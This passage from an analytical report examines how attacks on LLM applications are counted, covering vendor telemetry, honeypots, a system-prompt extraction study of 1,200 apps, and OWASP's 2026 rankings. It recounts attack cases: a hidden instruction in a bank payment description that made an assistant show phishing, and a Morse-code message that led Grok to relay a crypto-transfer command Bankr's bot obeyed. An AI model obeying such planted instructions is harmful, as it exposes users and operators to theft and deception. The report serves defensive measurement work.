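|---|---|---:|
| WildChat | Free, anonymous access in return for consent | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People trying out and comparing models | 3.08% |
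| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users chose to share them | 0.16% |

WildChat's rate is nearly 40 times ShareGPT's. Much of the gap probably comes from who took part and what they were willing to share, since few people publish conversations that embarrass them. Differences in models and dates may explain some of it, and the LMSYS-Chat-1M figure is based on a sample of 1,000.

About 89% of the flagged user messages in WildChat were sexual, so the flag rates are not attack rates. The collections are most useful for studying jailbreaks but, like the decoy servers, they can't show how often people attack a shop's AI assistant.

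### Who gains from a high figure?

Guardrail vendors profit when companies worry about attacks, and their reports are also advertisements. But nobody else has comparable records from so many protected applications, so ignoring these reports would mean ignoring most of the production evidence. The vendors' financial interest is a reason to ask how they produced their figures, but it doesn't prove the figures false. Vendors can also be candid about the limits of their data. In its *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), a survey of professionals, Lakera warns that the results are unweighted and that readers should treat small differences as directional.

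Vendors have an incentive to publish their most striking results, which can mislead readers even if every number is correct. Suppose a vendor tracks 20 categories of attack, none of which is really changing, and random variation gives each an independent 10% chance of rising sharply in a given quarter. The chance that at least one rises sharply is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the vendor publishes only the most striking result, it will report an alarming trend in most quarters. Vendors could avoid this by choosing their measures in advance and publishing all of them every time.

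Model providers have mixed incentives. Anthropic says it publishes its cases because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse. Such reports can also make a provider look vigilant, particularly when every case ends with a ban. A full count of misuse, however, might make its models look dangerous. Academic researchers also benefit from striking results, but they more often publish data that others can check.

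Developers of ordinary applications may prefer not to publish attack data. A shop that announced 10,000 attacks on its assistant could seem less safe than a competitor that kept quiet, even if the competitor had received more. The details might also help attackers or raise awkward questions from customers and regulators. If developers do stay silent, published figures will come disproportionately from companies that sell protection against attacks.

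## What do the data say about successful attacks and harm?

Even a representative sample of LLM applications would mainly count attempted attacks. A sensor can record a hostile prompt when it arrives, but the prompt's effect often depends on events the sensor doesn't record.

### Why outcomes are harder to record

Telemetry can't show whether a blocked attack would have succeeded. If a guardrail stops a request for the kettle shop's system prompt, for example, the model never answers it. Some blocked prompts would have failed anyway, though the vendor may count them as prevented attacks. Analysts could estimate how many by replaying blocked prompts against a private copy of the application, with its tools disconnected from real orders and payments.

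The success rate also depends on whether the denominator includes blocked attempts. If people make 1,000 attempts, the guardrail blocks 900, and 20 of the other 100 achieve their aim, the success rate is 2% of all attempts or 20% of those that reached the model. Pillar's 20% figure from 2024 may measure neither of these, since it describes attempts that got past guardrails, and an attempt can do that and still fail.

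When an attack gets a reply, an outside researcher can't compare it with the real system prompt, and so may mistake a prompt the model made up for a leaked one.

Harm may also occur in a different system from the one that logged the attack. Suppose a customer persuades the assistant to issue a return label for a kettle they never bought. The guardrail's log contains a polite conversation about a return, and the loss appears a week later, when the payment system issues a refund. To connect the two, someone has to notice the bad refund and trace it to the conversation before the log is deleted.

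### What a success rate has to specify

An attack success rate depends on how success is defined and on the person or program that judges each attempt. If a customer tricks the assistant into writing "I have refunded you in full", a judge that reads only the reply will probably record a success, while one that checks the payment system will record a failure if the assistant has no refund tool. Checking the payment system is better for detecting theft, but reading the reply may be more useful to a shop that feels obliged to honour its assistant's promises.

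The rate also needs a unit. A 2% success rate per attempt sounds low, but attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success on each. For *p* = 2%:

- five attempts: 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%
- fifty attempts: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

Real attempts are not independent, partly because applications differ. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed against one application in ten, and none succeed against the other nine. The average success rate is still 2% per attempt. But against an application chosen at random, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 6.7% with five attempts and only 10% with fifty, because repeated attempts never succeed against nine of the ten applications.

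Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises the success rate per attacker. If an attacker's chance rises from 2% on the first attempt to 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% on the next four, the chance of at least one success in five is 27%. An operator that suspends accounts after two suspicious requests lowers the rate. The success rate per attempt is therefore not enough to calculate the success rate per attacker, which requires following attackers and counting how many eventually succeed.

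### Testing 1,200 applications for prompt leaks

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured attack success per application in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They tried to extract the system prompts of 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They succeeded with 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (88.7%), and the success rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms.

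The 88.7% figure is the share of applications that leaked in response to at least one of several queries, not the share of attempts that worked. The researchers submitted each query ten times. An application that refused most of the queries but reliably answered one would still count as leaking.

To rule out invented prompts, the researchers asked the developers they could reach whether the text was genuine. In other cases, they counted the text as a leak only if at least seven of ten runs of the same query returned consistent content and two researchers independently judged it to be a leak.

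The second test would miss many unstable leaks. Suppose a query extracts the real prompt 30% of the time. An attacker who tried it ten times would have a 97% chance of getting the prompt at least once, but the query would have only about a 1% chance of working in seven or more of the ten runs. Checking for consistency is less effective at preventing researchers from mistaking an invented prompt for the real one, because a model could infer much the same instructions each time from an application's name and purpose. Developers' confirmations are better evidence, but the platform totals combine both kinds.

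About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had a system prompt that included an instruction not to reveal it. This figure alone doesn't show whether such instructions help, because the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak are unknown. But even if all 136 had the instruction, which is the best case for its effectiveness, 553 of the 689 applications with it (80%) would still have leaked, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion that these instructions offer limited protection holds.

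The harm these leaks could cause varied widely. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, which would help someone copy it. Only 4.7% contained material from the application's private documents, 2.9% contained the developer's personal details, and 1.6% (about 17 applications) contained access secrets such as API keys, which let software use a paid service. A popular travel planner's prompt included the developer's key for a mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense.

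All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports of the leaks, but only Alibaba and Baidu rated their severity, both as "medium". In its 2026 guidance, OWASP tells developers to assume that users can discover hidden text and not to put secrets in it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP rates such exposure anywhere from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker could do next.

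### From a flaw to an attack

Yang and colleagues showed that the applications were vulnerable, but not that anyone else had attacked them. A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could use, and it is much easier to find than exploitation, which is an attacker's actual use of the flaw. A researcher can demonstrate a vulnerability in an afternoon, but finding exploitation requires records of what other people did.

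The online bank Bunq had a flaw of this kind. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how testers from the security company Blue41 sent €0.02 to a customer's account with an instruction hidden in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and presented a personalised phishing message. This was a demonstration, with no criminal or real victim. Bunq has more than 20 million customers, but that figure is only an upper limit on how many people the flaw could have exposed, not a measure of how many it harmed.

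Bunq could look for exploitation better than most companies, because a bank keeps the description of every payment. It could search those descriptions for text addressed to an AI system to see whether anyone else had tried the attack. If it still had the assistant's replies to customers with those payments, it could also check whether the attack worked.

Demonstrations can also cluster and resemble a wave of attacks. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (2026) that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their results are good evidence that agents are fragile, but the timing reflects when the researchers finished and published their work.

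Databases of software flaws have the same limitation. According to Yang and colleagues, CVE-2024-5184, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, reports that crafted prompts could make an email assistant expose its system prompt and disclose data. The entry doesn't show whether anyone has exploited the flaw, or how often.

### Two thefts from one service

Two thefts in May 2026 show what evidence is needed to establish that prompt injection caused harm. Both involved Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency from plain-language instructions. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with its bot, including the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok.

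In the first theft, an attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. The translation was a command to Bankr's bot, which treated Grok's public reply as a genuine order and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* valued the tokens at around $200,000.

The evidence that Grok's reply caused the transfer is strong. The reply was public and contained the instruction that Bankr's bot carried out, and the transfer was on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. The history of Bankr's defences also supports this explanation. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers had not carried the protection over to the latest version. Bankr restored the block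 after the theft.

Some details are less certain, partly because both outlets relied on other publications. Attack of the Fanboy writes that the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a membership token that gave it permission to make transfers, while The Insider writes that the attacker found the token already there. In both accounts, an injected command moved the money. The size of the harm also depends on when it is measured, because Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had come back, which would leave about $40,000 missing.

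Someone would have had to combine both companies' prompt logs to identify the theft. Grok had received a request for a translation, and Bankr's bot had received a command from the account that controlled the wallet.

The loss in the second theft is confirmed, but its cause is disputed. On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets and promised to reimburse the owners. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) estimated the losses at $170,000 or more. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, blamed an interaction between Grok and Bankr's bot much like the one in the first theft.

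However, the post by Yu that The Merkle reproduces gives the bot's own reply as the source of this explanation. That is weak evidence, because a language model asked about a theft may repeat what people wrote about an earlier one. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Austen Allred, one of the victims, had a different view. He had found no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the wallet's private keys some other way. Bankr told victims to set up new wallets on a clean device and check their computers for malware. This advice makes more sense if someone stole the keys, although a cautious company might give it anyway.

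Bankr's records could show whether the attacker used prompt injection. If so, the bot's log should contain a command for each unauthorised transfer, whereas a thief with the private keys could have moved the money without sending the bot anything. Until someone publishes those records, only the first theft should count as harm that prompt injection demonstrably caused.

### OWASP's count of incidents

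Earlier editions of OWASP's list of LLM risks relied on practitioners' votes. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in a press release that for the 2026 edition the project was "testing that community expertise against thousands of real-world incidents" (OWASP, 2026).

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
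| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data that reaches an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Damage from a model with more tools, permissions or independence than it needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised models, data or components from outside |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Corrupted data or models that change an application's behaviour |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or disrupts the service |
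| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong but credible output that influences a person or program |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Exposure of the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the similarity search that selects text for the model |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Software that uses the model's output without checking it |

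The eighth risk was called system prompt leakage in 2025. OWASP has since widened it to cover other hidden text.

Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project had collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. The project then built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which (86%) contained enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because OWASP did not want a single noisy year of data to override the vote.

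The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. They also differed on prompt injection, which came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

OWASP may not have simply averaged the ranks. Invicti says the vote and the incident data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If that means it came second in both, its weighted average rank would be 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incident data, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and disclosure would have ranked first. OWASP may instead have combined scores. For example, if disclosure scored 80 out of 100 in the incident data and injection scored 5, injection would need a lead of more than 25 points in the vote to finish first. In either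 case, injection ranks first because of the vote, so the ranking is not evidence that it causes the most incidents.

The 7,714 records also aren't a count of attacks. Many came from vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. Other records involve no attacker. For example, a coding assistant might report a security flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer might waste hours looking for it. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) concludes from the rise of misinformation that the most expensive failures have no attacker. The ranking doesn't support that, because it reflects how often each kind of failure appears in the records, not how much each one cost.

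### Why injection ranks low in the incident data

OWASP attributes the low number of injection incidents to strong defences, which it calls a defense effect. Invicti goes further and tells readers that low incident counts mean the defences are working. But a high count would also have justified ranking injection first, by showing that attacks succeed, so the explanation needs to be tested with something other than incident counts.

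At least four other explanations could produce the same low count, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Few successes in well-defended applications, but many in similar ones without defences |
| Victims don't report attacks | Insurers and investigators hold many cases that are missing from public databases |
| The chosen databases contain few injections | Injection's rank changes sharply from one database to another |
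| Analysts label the outcome instead of the cause | Many cases under disclosure or excessive agency began with an injection |
| Harmful attacks are rare even without defences | Complete records from poorly defended applications contain few harmful cases |

The first Bankr theft fits OWASP's explanation because it followed the loss of a defence against that attack. But it is one case, and the explanation fits harm databases better than vulnerability databases. A team that works hard on injection will look for injection flaws and may well report those it finds in other companies' products. This work could add vulnerability records even as it prevents attacks. OWASP could check this by ranking the records from each type of database separately. If defences are the reason, injection should rank lower in the harm records than in the vulnerability records.

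Developers very likely under-report attacks on their own products, since they have little reason to publicise them. Model providers may also not count a successful injection as a bug. Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because nobody can fix them individually. However, under-reporting lowers injection's rank only if it affects injection more than other risks. It may, because a person who receives a wrong answer can see it, while a customer whose assistant obeyed a hidden instruction might never find out.

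The choice of databases can change the measured share of injections even when the attacks stay the same. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 records in a vulnerability database, or 15%, are injections. If analysts add 5,000 records of harm from news reports, of which 50 are injections, the share falls to 200 out of 6,000, or 3.3%. Curated lists differ even more. Claw Times (2026) reports that OWASP's round-up for 1 January to 11 April 2026 contained eight major incidents. In one, attackers used Claude as a tool to breach Mexican government agencies, which was not an attack on an LLM application.

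Outsiders can already test part of this explanation with *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 real-world and research incidents labelled by OWASP category. It is almost the same size as OWASP's collection, but the two may not share any records. The dataset's sources include the US National Vulnerability Database and several collections of AI incidents, according to *genai incidents*, its software package. After excluding the research demonstrations, outsiders could count injections separately for each source. They would need to treat the labels with care, because the dataset marks some entries as curated or reviewed and others as automatic.

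Labelling could also have a large effect on prompt injection's share of incidents. Respan (2026), which sells tools for testing agents, explains that excessive agency covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave. Analysts could file the first Bankr theft under prompt injection, because of the Morse code message, or under excessive agency, because the bot could move large sums without anyone's approval. Improper output handling would also fit, since the bot trusted Grok's output. If 300 of 3,000 incidents began with an injection, and analysts filed 120 under disclosure and 130 under excessive agency, only 50 would remain under injection, and its share would fall from 10% to 1.7%. OWASP could measure the effect by giving each record one label for the cause and another for the outcome. The 1,075 records it couldn't classify might also matter, because short records are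 more likely to include what happened than how.

Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) treats the low count as accurate and concludes that exploitation of prompt injection in production is "increasingly rare", mainly because of prevention. The count can't show a trend, because the 2026 edition was the first to use incident data. It is more plausible that exploitation is currently rare, at least for indirect injection. In laboratory tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed instructions planted on web pages in only 1.6% of runs.

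Yang and colleagues' results are strong evidence that at least one kind of injection often succeeds. System-prompt extraction worked against 1,064 applications, about half of which had told the model to refuse. Most of those leaks exposed no passwords, keys or personal data, so few would probably have entered a public database even if criminals had caused them. Injections could therefore succeed often but rarely cause harm. OWASP's count would be low in that case, just as it would if injections rarely succeeded.

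## Why do studies disagree, and can their figures be compared?

The labelling problem in OWASP's incident records also affects counts of attacks. Suppose a guardrail flags 1,000 attacks on the kettle shop's assistant. In 600, the attacker wants the system prompt. In 700, the attacker uses role-play, such as pretending to be the assistant's developer. Users typed 950 of the 1,000 attacks, and the other 50 arrived in retrieved documents.

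Reports on the same attacks could correctly have different leading threats, depending on how they classify the attacks. The leading threat would be system-prompt extraction (60% of attacks) in a report organised by aim, role-play (70%) in one organised by technique, and direct injection (95%) in one organised by route.

These categories overlap. Because 600 and 700 add up to 300 more than the 1,000 attacks, at least 300 attacks used role-play to seek the system prompt. If the software allows only one label per attack and technique takes priority, only attempts without role-play are counted as extraction. There are at most 300 of those, so extraction's share falls from 60% to 30% or less. If aim takes priority instead, role-play's share falls from 70% to between 10% and 40%. Publishers could avoid the problem by recording aim, technique and route in separate fields, but the category schemes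 they can borrow don't separate them.

### OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP's ten risks are different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is an outcome, and excessive agency is a design fault, so a poisoned review that makes an agent email out customer data could go under any of the three. Vector and embedding weaknesses belong to one component of an application, and misinformation needs no attacker. This makes the list a poor basis for percentages, though it does no harm to a developer deciding what to fix. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, notes that the 2026 guidance itself emphasises how much AI risks overlap.

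MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks involving AI, separates an attacker's objectives, called tactics, from the specific actions, called techniques. One technique can serve several tactics. Elzer and colleagues list 16 tactics, and when they sorted the behaviour they saw on their decoy servers, they put prompt injection under credential access, discovery and collection. Adding up the events under each tactic could therefore count the same prompt three times. ATLAS also covers attacks carried out with AI, so a total based on it may include attacks that didn't target an LLM application.

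The table shows plausible labels for three events at the shop.

| Event | OWASP 2025 | OWASP 2026 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tricks the assistant into reciting its system prompt | Prompt injection or system prompt leakage | Prompt injection or hidden context exposure | Prompt injection, for collection |
| A user tricks it into listing its tools | Prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure | Prompt injection or hidden context exposure | Prompt injection, for discovery |
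| A planted review makes it issue refunds | Prompt injection or excessive agency | Prompt injection or excessive agency | Prompt injection, for impact |

Tables that match the categories of one scheme to those of another can't convert counts between the schemes. For example, *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal website, puts prompt injection, system prompt leakage and "agent goal hijack" in a single domain. An analyst with only that domain's total could not split it into the three categories without going back to the prompts.

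Agent goal hijack comes from another OWASP list, a top ten for agents first published in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agent list covers models that take actions and have their own tools and memory. A coding agent that follows a planted instruction could fit both lists. If a vendor switched from the LLM list to the agent list to classify attacks on its agent customers, its count of prompt injections would fall even if attackers' behavior didn't change. OWASP's *Input threats* uses a different classification, which lists prompt injection alongside evasion, data extraction, model exfiltration and resource exhaustion.

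### How a renamed category breaks a time series

"System prompt leakage" joined OWASP's list in the 2025 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and became "hidden context exposure" in 2026. The security-training company SecureFlag says the new category also covers developer instructions, retrieved policy text, tool descriptions and any other rules the application gives the model but not the user.

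Suppose a vendor records 1,000 attacks in 2025, of which 500 seek the system prompt, 150 seek tool descriptions and 50 seek retrieved policy text. It reports that system prompt leakage makes up 50% of attacks. In 2026, attempts on the system prompt fall to 400 and everything else stays the same, leaving 900 attacks. The vendor now reports a broader category, hidden context exposure, which combines all three kinds and covers 600 attacks, or 67%. A chart that joined the two figures would show a rise from 50% to 67%, although the share of attacks seeking the system prompt fell to 44%.

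The vendor could make the 2025 and 2026 figures roughly comparable by labelling the 2025 attacks under both definitions. The new definition gives 70% for 2025, which is 1.4 times the old figure. Dividing the 2026 figure by 1.4 gives 48%, which correctly shows a fall from 2025. This estimate is higher than the true 44% because the mix of targets changed. Keeping a separate label for the system prompt would make the estimate unnecessary.

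The new definition could also lower some counts. SecureFlag considers exposure security-relevant when the hidden text contains or reveals something that materially helps an attacker, such as a secret or a trust boundary. An analyst who applied that condition strictly would not count a recited prompt that only tells the assistant to be brief.

Other categories kept their names but changed in scope. Invicti reports that prompt injection now explicitly covers instructions hidden in images and audio, and instructions that persist in a model's memory. Improper output handling also grew in scope, though it dropped to last place. Any chart that uses OWASP's labels therefore needs the edition next to each figure.

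### What the main studies counted

The next table shows what each main study measured. "Denominator" means the total that a study divides by to get its shares or rates.

| Study | Population | Sensor | Unit | Denominator | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar Security | Over 2,000 LLM applications | Pillar's telemetry | Attempt, undefined | Attempts, number not given | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | Three months, published October 2024 |
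| Lakera | Customers' applications and game players | Guardrail | Attack, undefined | Attacks, number not given | Text labelled as an attack, including probes | 30 days in late 2025 |
| Check Point Research | Customers' applications | Guardrail | Detection | Probably all prompts | Short and long prompts that the detector flags | January–May 2026 |
| Elzer and colleagues | Four Ollama decoys | Honeypot | Request or source address | All requests | Any contact | June–September 2026 |
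| HIVE-AI | One site imitating five AI services | Honeypot | Request or source address | All requests | Requests to the decoy | 20 days |
| GreyNoise | Ollama decoys | Honeypot | Session | All sessions | Sessions with the decoys | October 2025–January 2026 |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Common Crawl | Web scan | Page or host | All pages or hosts searched | Text that matches known injection phrases | October 2025 |
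| Google | Common Crawl | Web scan | Unclear | Not given | Planted instructions classified as malicious | November 2025–February 2026 |
| Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 | Web pages in its telemetry | Web telemetry | Instruction | Instructions, number not given | Instructions planted for AI systems | Published March 2026 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 applications on six platforms | Researchers' own attacks | Application | Applications tested | A system prompt that leaked at least once | Published 2026 |
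| OWASP 2026 | Public databases of flaws and harm | Classifiers run on the records | Record | Records with enough detail | Any LLM risk, with or without an attacker | About a year |

Few of these studies match in more than two or three columns. The table below shows whether the figures are comparable for the pairs of studies that readers are most likely to put side by side.

| Pair | Comparable? | Reason |
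|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues' cloud and university decoys | Yes | Same software, dates and unit |
| Elzer and colleagues and HIVE-AI | In part | Only HIVE-AI's Ollama traffic matches |
| Elzer and colleagues and GreyNoise | After conversion | One counts requests and the other sessions |
| Khodayari and colleagues and Google | In part | Same archive, but different searches and definitions |
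| Pillar Security and Lakera | No | Techniques against aims, with different populations |
| Lakera and Check Point Research | No | Aims against prompt lengths |
| Lakera and Elzer and colleagues | No | Applications with users against decoys without any |
| Lakera and Yang and colleagues | No | Share of attempts against success per application |

The decoy figures could realistically be converted because Elzer and colleagues have released a version of their data with the callers' identities disguised. Their software groups requests into one session if they come from the same address and client software, and it ends the session after 30 minutes without a request. A script that sends one request every 40 minutes would therefore count as 36 sessions a day, but as a single long session under a 60-minute rule. To compare the two studies, an analyst would need to obtain GreyNoise's rule and apply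 it to the Danish data.

Both web scans searched the same public archive, so if Google published the totals behind its 32% rise, readers could compare them with the other study's prevalence figures. The definitions would still differ, but outsiders could run one study's search on the months the other study covered.

### Adjusting for different customers

Two vendors with identical detectors and definitions can report very different attack rates because they have different customers. Suppose that at both vendors, support bots receive 5 attacks per 10,000 requests and coding agents receive 40. Support bots handle 90% of the requests at vendor A and 40% at vendor B, and coding agents handle the rest. Vendor A would then report 8.5 attacks per 10,000 requests, and vendor B would report 26.

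- Vendor A: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 attacks per 10,000 requests
- Vendor B: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 40 = 26 attacks per 10,000 requests

Vendor B's overall rate is three times as high, although the rate for each kind of application is the same at both vendors. Standardisation removes the difference by applying both vendors' rates to the same mix of requests. If half the requests go to each kind of application, both vendors have an overall rate of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5. Epidemiologists use the same method to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations.

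When the underlying rates differ, the choice of mix can determine which vendor has the higher adjusted rate. If vendor B's rates were 10 for support bots and 30 for coding agents, a mix of 90% support bots and 10% coding agents would give 8.5 for A and 12 for B. A mix of 40% support bots and 60% coding agents would reverse the order, giving 26 for A and 22 for B. No single adjusted figure is correct, and for a reader who runs support bots, the relevant rates are those for support bots.

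The adjustment is possible only if each vendor publishes the number of requests and the number of attacks for each type of application. Vendors must also use the same unit, the same definition of an attack and the same application types. Agreeing on types is difficult because some applications fit more than one, such as a support bot that can issue refunds and is therefore also an agent. Vendors need to publish counts as well as rates because some groups will be small, which makes their rates imprecise. Eight attacks in 2,000 requests is a rate of 40 per 10,000, with a 95% margin of error of about 28 per 10,000 even if the attacks are independent.

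A vendor that won't release its rates by customer type could still publish its customer mix. Suppose B publishes only its 40/60 mix and its overall rate of 39. Applying vendor A's rates to that mix gives an expected rate of 26, so B's rate is 1.5 times what its mix would explain. The excess might come from more determined attackers or from a detector that raises more false alarms. Adjusting for customer mix can't correct for those false alarms.

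### What network security learned

In *The Age of DDoScovery*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile industry figures on an older kind of attack, distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working. They read 24 reports by 22 companies, then compared ten data sets covering 2019 to mid-2023. The team included employees of Akamai and Netscout, which sell protection against these attacks, and this helps explain how it got the data.

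Most of the industry reports described a general increase in attacks. Two reported a rise in reflection attacks, which bounce traffic off other people's servers, while three reported a fall. Even the most detailed reports did not clearly explain how the companies identified an attack, and some reports chose numbers that made the problem look worse. The researchers note that a 500% rise may be a small change in absolute terms.

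The underlying data also disagreed. Attacks sent straight to the target rose over the whole period in four of five data sets and declined slightly in the fifth, from Akamai. After smoothing, Akamai's series and one from a European internet exchange tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.45. Akamai sees only traffic that customers route through its network, and only customers that control their own block of addresses can route it that way. A guardrail vendor's data is similarly limited to its own customers, who are also an unusual group.

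Hiesgen and colleagues also checked whether different sensors had recorded the same victims. Two sets of honeypots and two "telescopes", which record stray traffic sent to unused addresses, together observed 28.5 million targets, counting an address once for each day it was attacked. Only 0.55% of these appeared in all four. That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the honeypots and the telescopes detect different types of attack. The two sets of honeypots detect the same type, and each shared just over half of its targets with the other. Earlier research they cite found that changing the definition of an attack altered the set of targets by 15–45%.

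Still, the comparison supported one claim made by several companies, that reflection attacks had dropped. All five data sets on these attacks showed a rise in 2020 and a fall in 2021. A trend is much more credible when sensors with different weaknesses all show it, even if their totals can't be compared. Google reported a rise in malicious web pages, and Check Point reported a rise in long malicious prompts. These would be stronger evidence that indirect injection is growing if an email provider's logs had also shown a rise over the same months.

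*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) studied threat-intelligence feeds, which list addresses or files that somebody has linked to attacks. It covered 47 feeds of addresses and 8 of malicious files. Of the addresses listed for scanning the internet, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses listed for guessing passwords and over 97% in the four other categories. Data from two years earlier showed much the same pattern.

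Low overlap between the feeds could mean that each caught a different part of a very large problem, or that many entries were wrong. The study compared the scanning feeds with a network telescope that had recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months. The telescope had also recorded 85% of the addresses in the feeds, so most entries were probably real. But all the feeds together included less than 2% of the telescope's scanners, and only about 10% of those that had contacted more than 10,000 addresses in a day.

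The overlap between LLM vendors might be higher, because people copy popular jailbreaks word for word, whereas addresses change constantly. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the planted instructions in their study. Nobody can check the overlap, because vendors don't publish lists to compare. Until they do, it would be unwise to assume that one vendor's ranking resembles another's.

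Li and colleagues found similar problems with labels and duplicates. Several feeds labeled an address "malicious" or "suspicious" without recording what it had done. One feed reposted all its old entries at the end of every month, so more than 64% of its addresses appeared seven times. A feed's size also did not indicate its quality.

Customers may not push vendors to publish better figures. *A different cup of TI*, a study of paid threat intelligence, reports interviews with 14 professionals who used it. Poor coverage bothered them less than wasted analyst time, and they mostly judged the products informally. If buyers of guardrails behave the same way, a vendor that publishes carefully chosen denominators for its figures will gain few sales by doing so.

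### Ways to share reports

Shared labels would be a first step towards making figures comparable. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, and Invicti notes that it specifies the version of each. A vendor could cite that appendix to show exactly which definitions it used, but it would still need to publish its rules for choosing between categories. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that standard formats for threat intelligence specify how to write down an indicator but leave its meaning vague.

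Mandatory incident reporting doesn't necessarily produce public data. The EU's NIS2 directive requires important organisations to tell an authority about incidents that significantly affect their services. Hiesgen and colleagues point out that such rules don't usually require anyone to publish the reports or share them with independent researchers. They want regulators to set the definitions, data formats and access terms that researchers need. A similar rule for LLM applications would also miss most failed attempts if it covered only significant incidents.

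Their own method requires less trust between companies. The academics sent Netscout and Akamai a list of targets, and each company reported how much of the list matched its private records. Netscout confirmed between 2% and 6% of the targets from each academic sensor, but 20% of those that all four sensors had recorded. The academic sensors had recorded 23% of the Netscout targets used in the comparison. The companies also reported trends as multiples of their own early attack counts, which kept the absolute numbers private.

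Guardrail vendors could do the same with a list of known attack prompts and source addresses. Each would report its number of matches, and researchers could estimate how much the vendors' records overlap without reading customers' conversations. Exact matching would miss reworded prompts, so the result would be a lower limit on the overlap. Zenity's search of its own telemetry for GreyNoise's source addresses was a small, one-sided version of this.

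### What a comparable report should disclose

The table below lists the minimum information a reader needs to compare two attack figures. It uses as an example Lakera's claim that nearly 60% of attacks were attempts to extract the system prompt.

| A report should state | What Lakera published with the 60% |
|---|---|
| The number of applications by type, with games and tests kept separate | Customers and game players together, without the split |
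| Where the sensor sat and what text it received | The sensor was Lakera Guard, but what it received depends on each customer |
| What one attack stands for | Not stated |
| The number of attacks and the number of requests | Neither |
| The definition of an attack, the labelling rules and the edition of any category scheme | Descriptions and examples, without labelling rules |
| The detector's version, threshold and error rates on production traffic | Not stated |
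| The dates, and any change of detector or customers in between | A 30-day window in the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| The share of attacks from the busiest sources and applications | Not stated |
| How many attacks the product blocked, and how many failed, succeeded or had unknown results | Not stated |

Most of the missing entries, like the game's share of attacks, are totals or settings that a vendor could publish without exposing any customer. Error rates take more work, because somebody has to read a sample of the prompts. Hiesgen and colleagues also suggest that companies keep old editions of their reports available, which takes almost no work.
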